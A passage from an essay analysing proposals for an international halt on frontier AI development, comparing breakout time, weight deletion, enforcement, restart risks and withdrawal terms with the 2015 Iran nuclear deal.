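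The comparison with Iran works well in one respect, since the proposal limits both chips and weights, just as the 2015 deal limited both centrifuges and enriched uranium.

One argument is that AI differs from uranium because each advance speeds up the next. The difference is smaller than this suggests, because enrichment also gets faster, and its last stretch is by far the shortest. But a strong model can do some of the remaining research, whereas enriched uranium doesn't help anyone run a centrifuge.

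Other differences are more serious:

- **Calculation.** Engineers could work out Iran's breakout time from its centrifuges and its stock. Nobody can say how much computing separates GPT-6 from an AI that improves itself, which is why the proposal needs such a wide margin.
- **Removal.** Iran shipped its uranium to Russia, and inspectors could measure what remained. No developer can yet prove that it has deleted every copy of a model.
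- **Enforcement.** Stronger countries pressed Iran to accept its limits. The United States and China would have to restrain each other while holding most of the strongest models themselves.

Destroying the weights would also gain only six to eight months, because nobody can recall the best open models, which the proposal estimates are only that far behind. Adding that lag to the one to two years gives a breakout time of roughly a year and a half to two years and eight months. This estimate is generous, because a team can usually repeat an advance faster than others first made it. The rest of the margin would have to come from cutting the number of chips.

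The Iran deal failed because the United States left it, which the author treats as unrelated to the deal's design. That is largely true, but a long breakout time is mainly meant to protect the other parties when someone leaves or cheats, and it helps only if they use the time. After 2019, diplomats failed to restore the limits while Iran's breakout time shrank.

### Lost benefits and the restart

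A halt would delay any benefits from more capable models, such as faster medical research. Scher and colleagues accept this delay but point out that people could keep using existing models and developing AI for particular purposes. They also think that even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction would be unacceptable. In a 2023 survey they cite, 38 per cent of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform people at every task. The case for a halt depends heavily on this estimate, because a reader who thinks the risk is far smaller has much less reason to give up the benefits.

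The end of a halt could also bring a sudden jump in capability. Finke warns that if developers were confident a fixed-term agreement would lapse, they could spend its last years preparing to expand. In Gan's baseline, each country has 16 times as much computing power after a two-year pause, enough to do research four times as fast at the same level of AI.

Safety research would continue during the pause, which might make the restart less dangerous. In Gan's simulation, a two-year pause by both countries cuts the risk of catastrophe from 80 to 7 per cent. Most of this reduction depends on the assumption that once one country reaches the most advanced level of AI in the model, the other no longer poses a danger. If the slower country keeps developing AI, the risk is 79 per cent with the two-year pause, compared with 99 per cent in a race.

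Governments could make the restart less abrupt by limiting chip production during the halt and then raising the training ceiling in steps. Finke found that none of the arms control and environmental treaties he surveyed sets conditions for ending the whole agreement, and most only describe how one country may leave. He recommends a fixed first period, during which a new organisation would work out when it was safe to relax the limits. A country could still withdraw in extraordinary circumstances after giving four months' notice. He chose four months partly because the fastest construction of a leading AI data centre took about that long.

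Four months is much shorter than the two to three years in the breakout proposal. Under the MIRI agreement, only members may own or operate AI chips that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised, so a country that withdrew would lose the right to its chips but still have them on its territory. If it refused to give them up and shut out the inspectors, it could begin a large training run almost at once. Other governments would have to rely on sanctions, export controls or force, unless the treaty had already reduced the number of chips any one country held.
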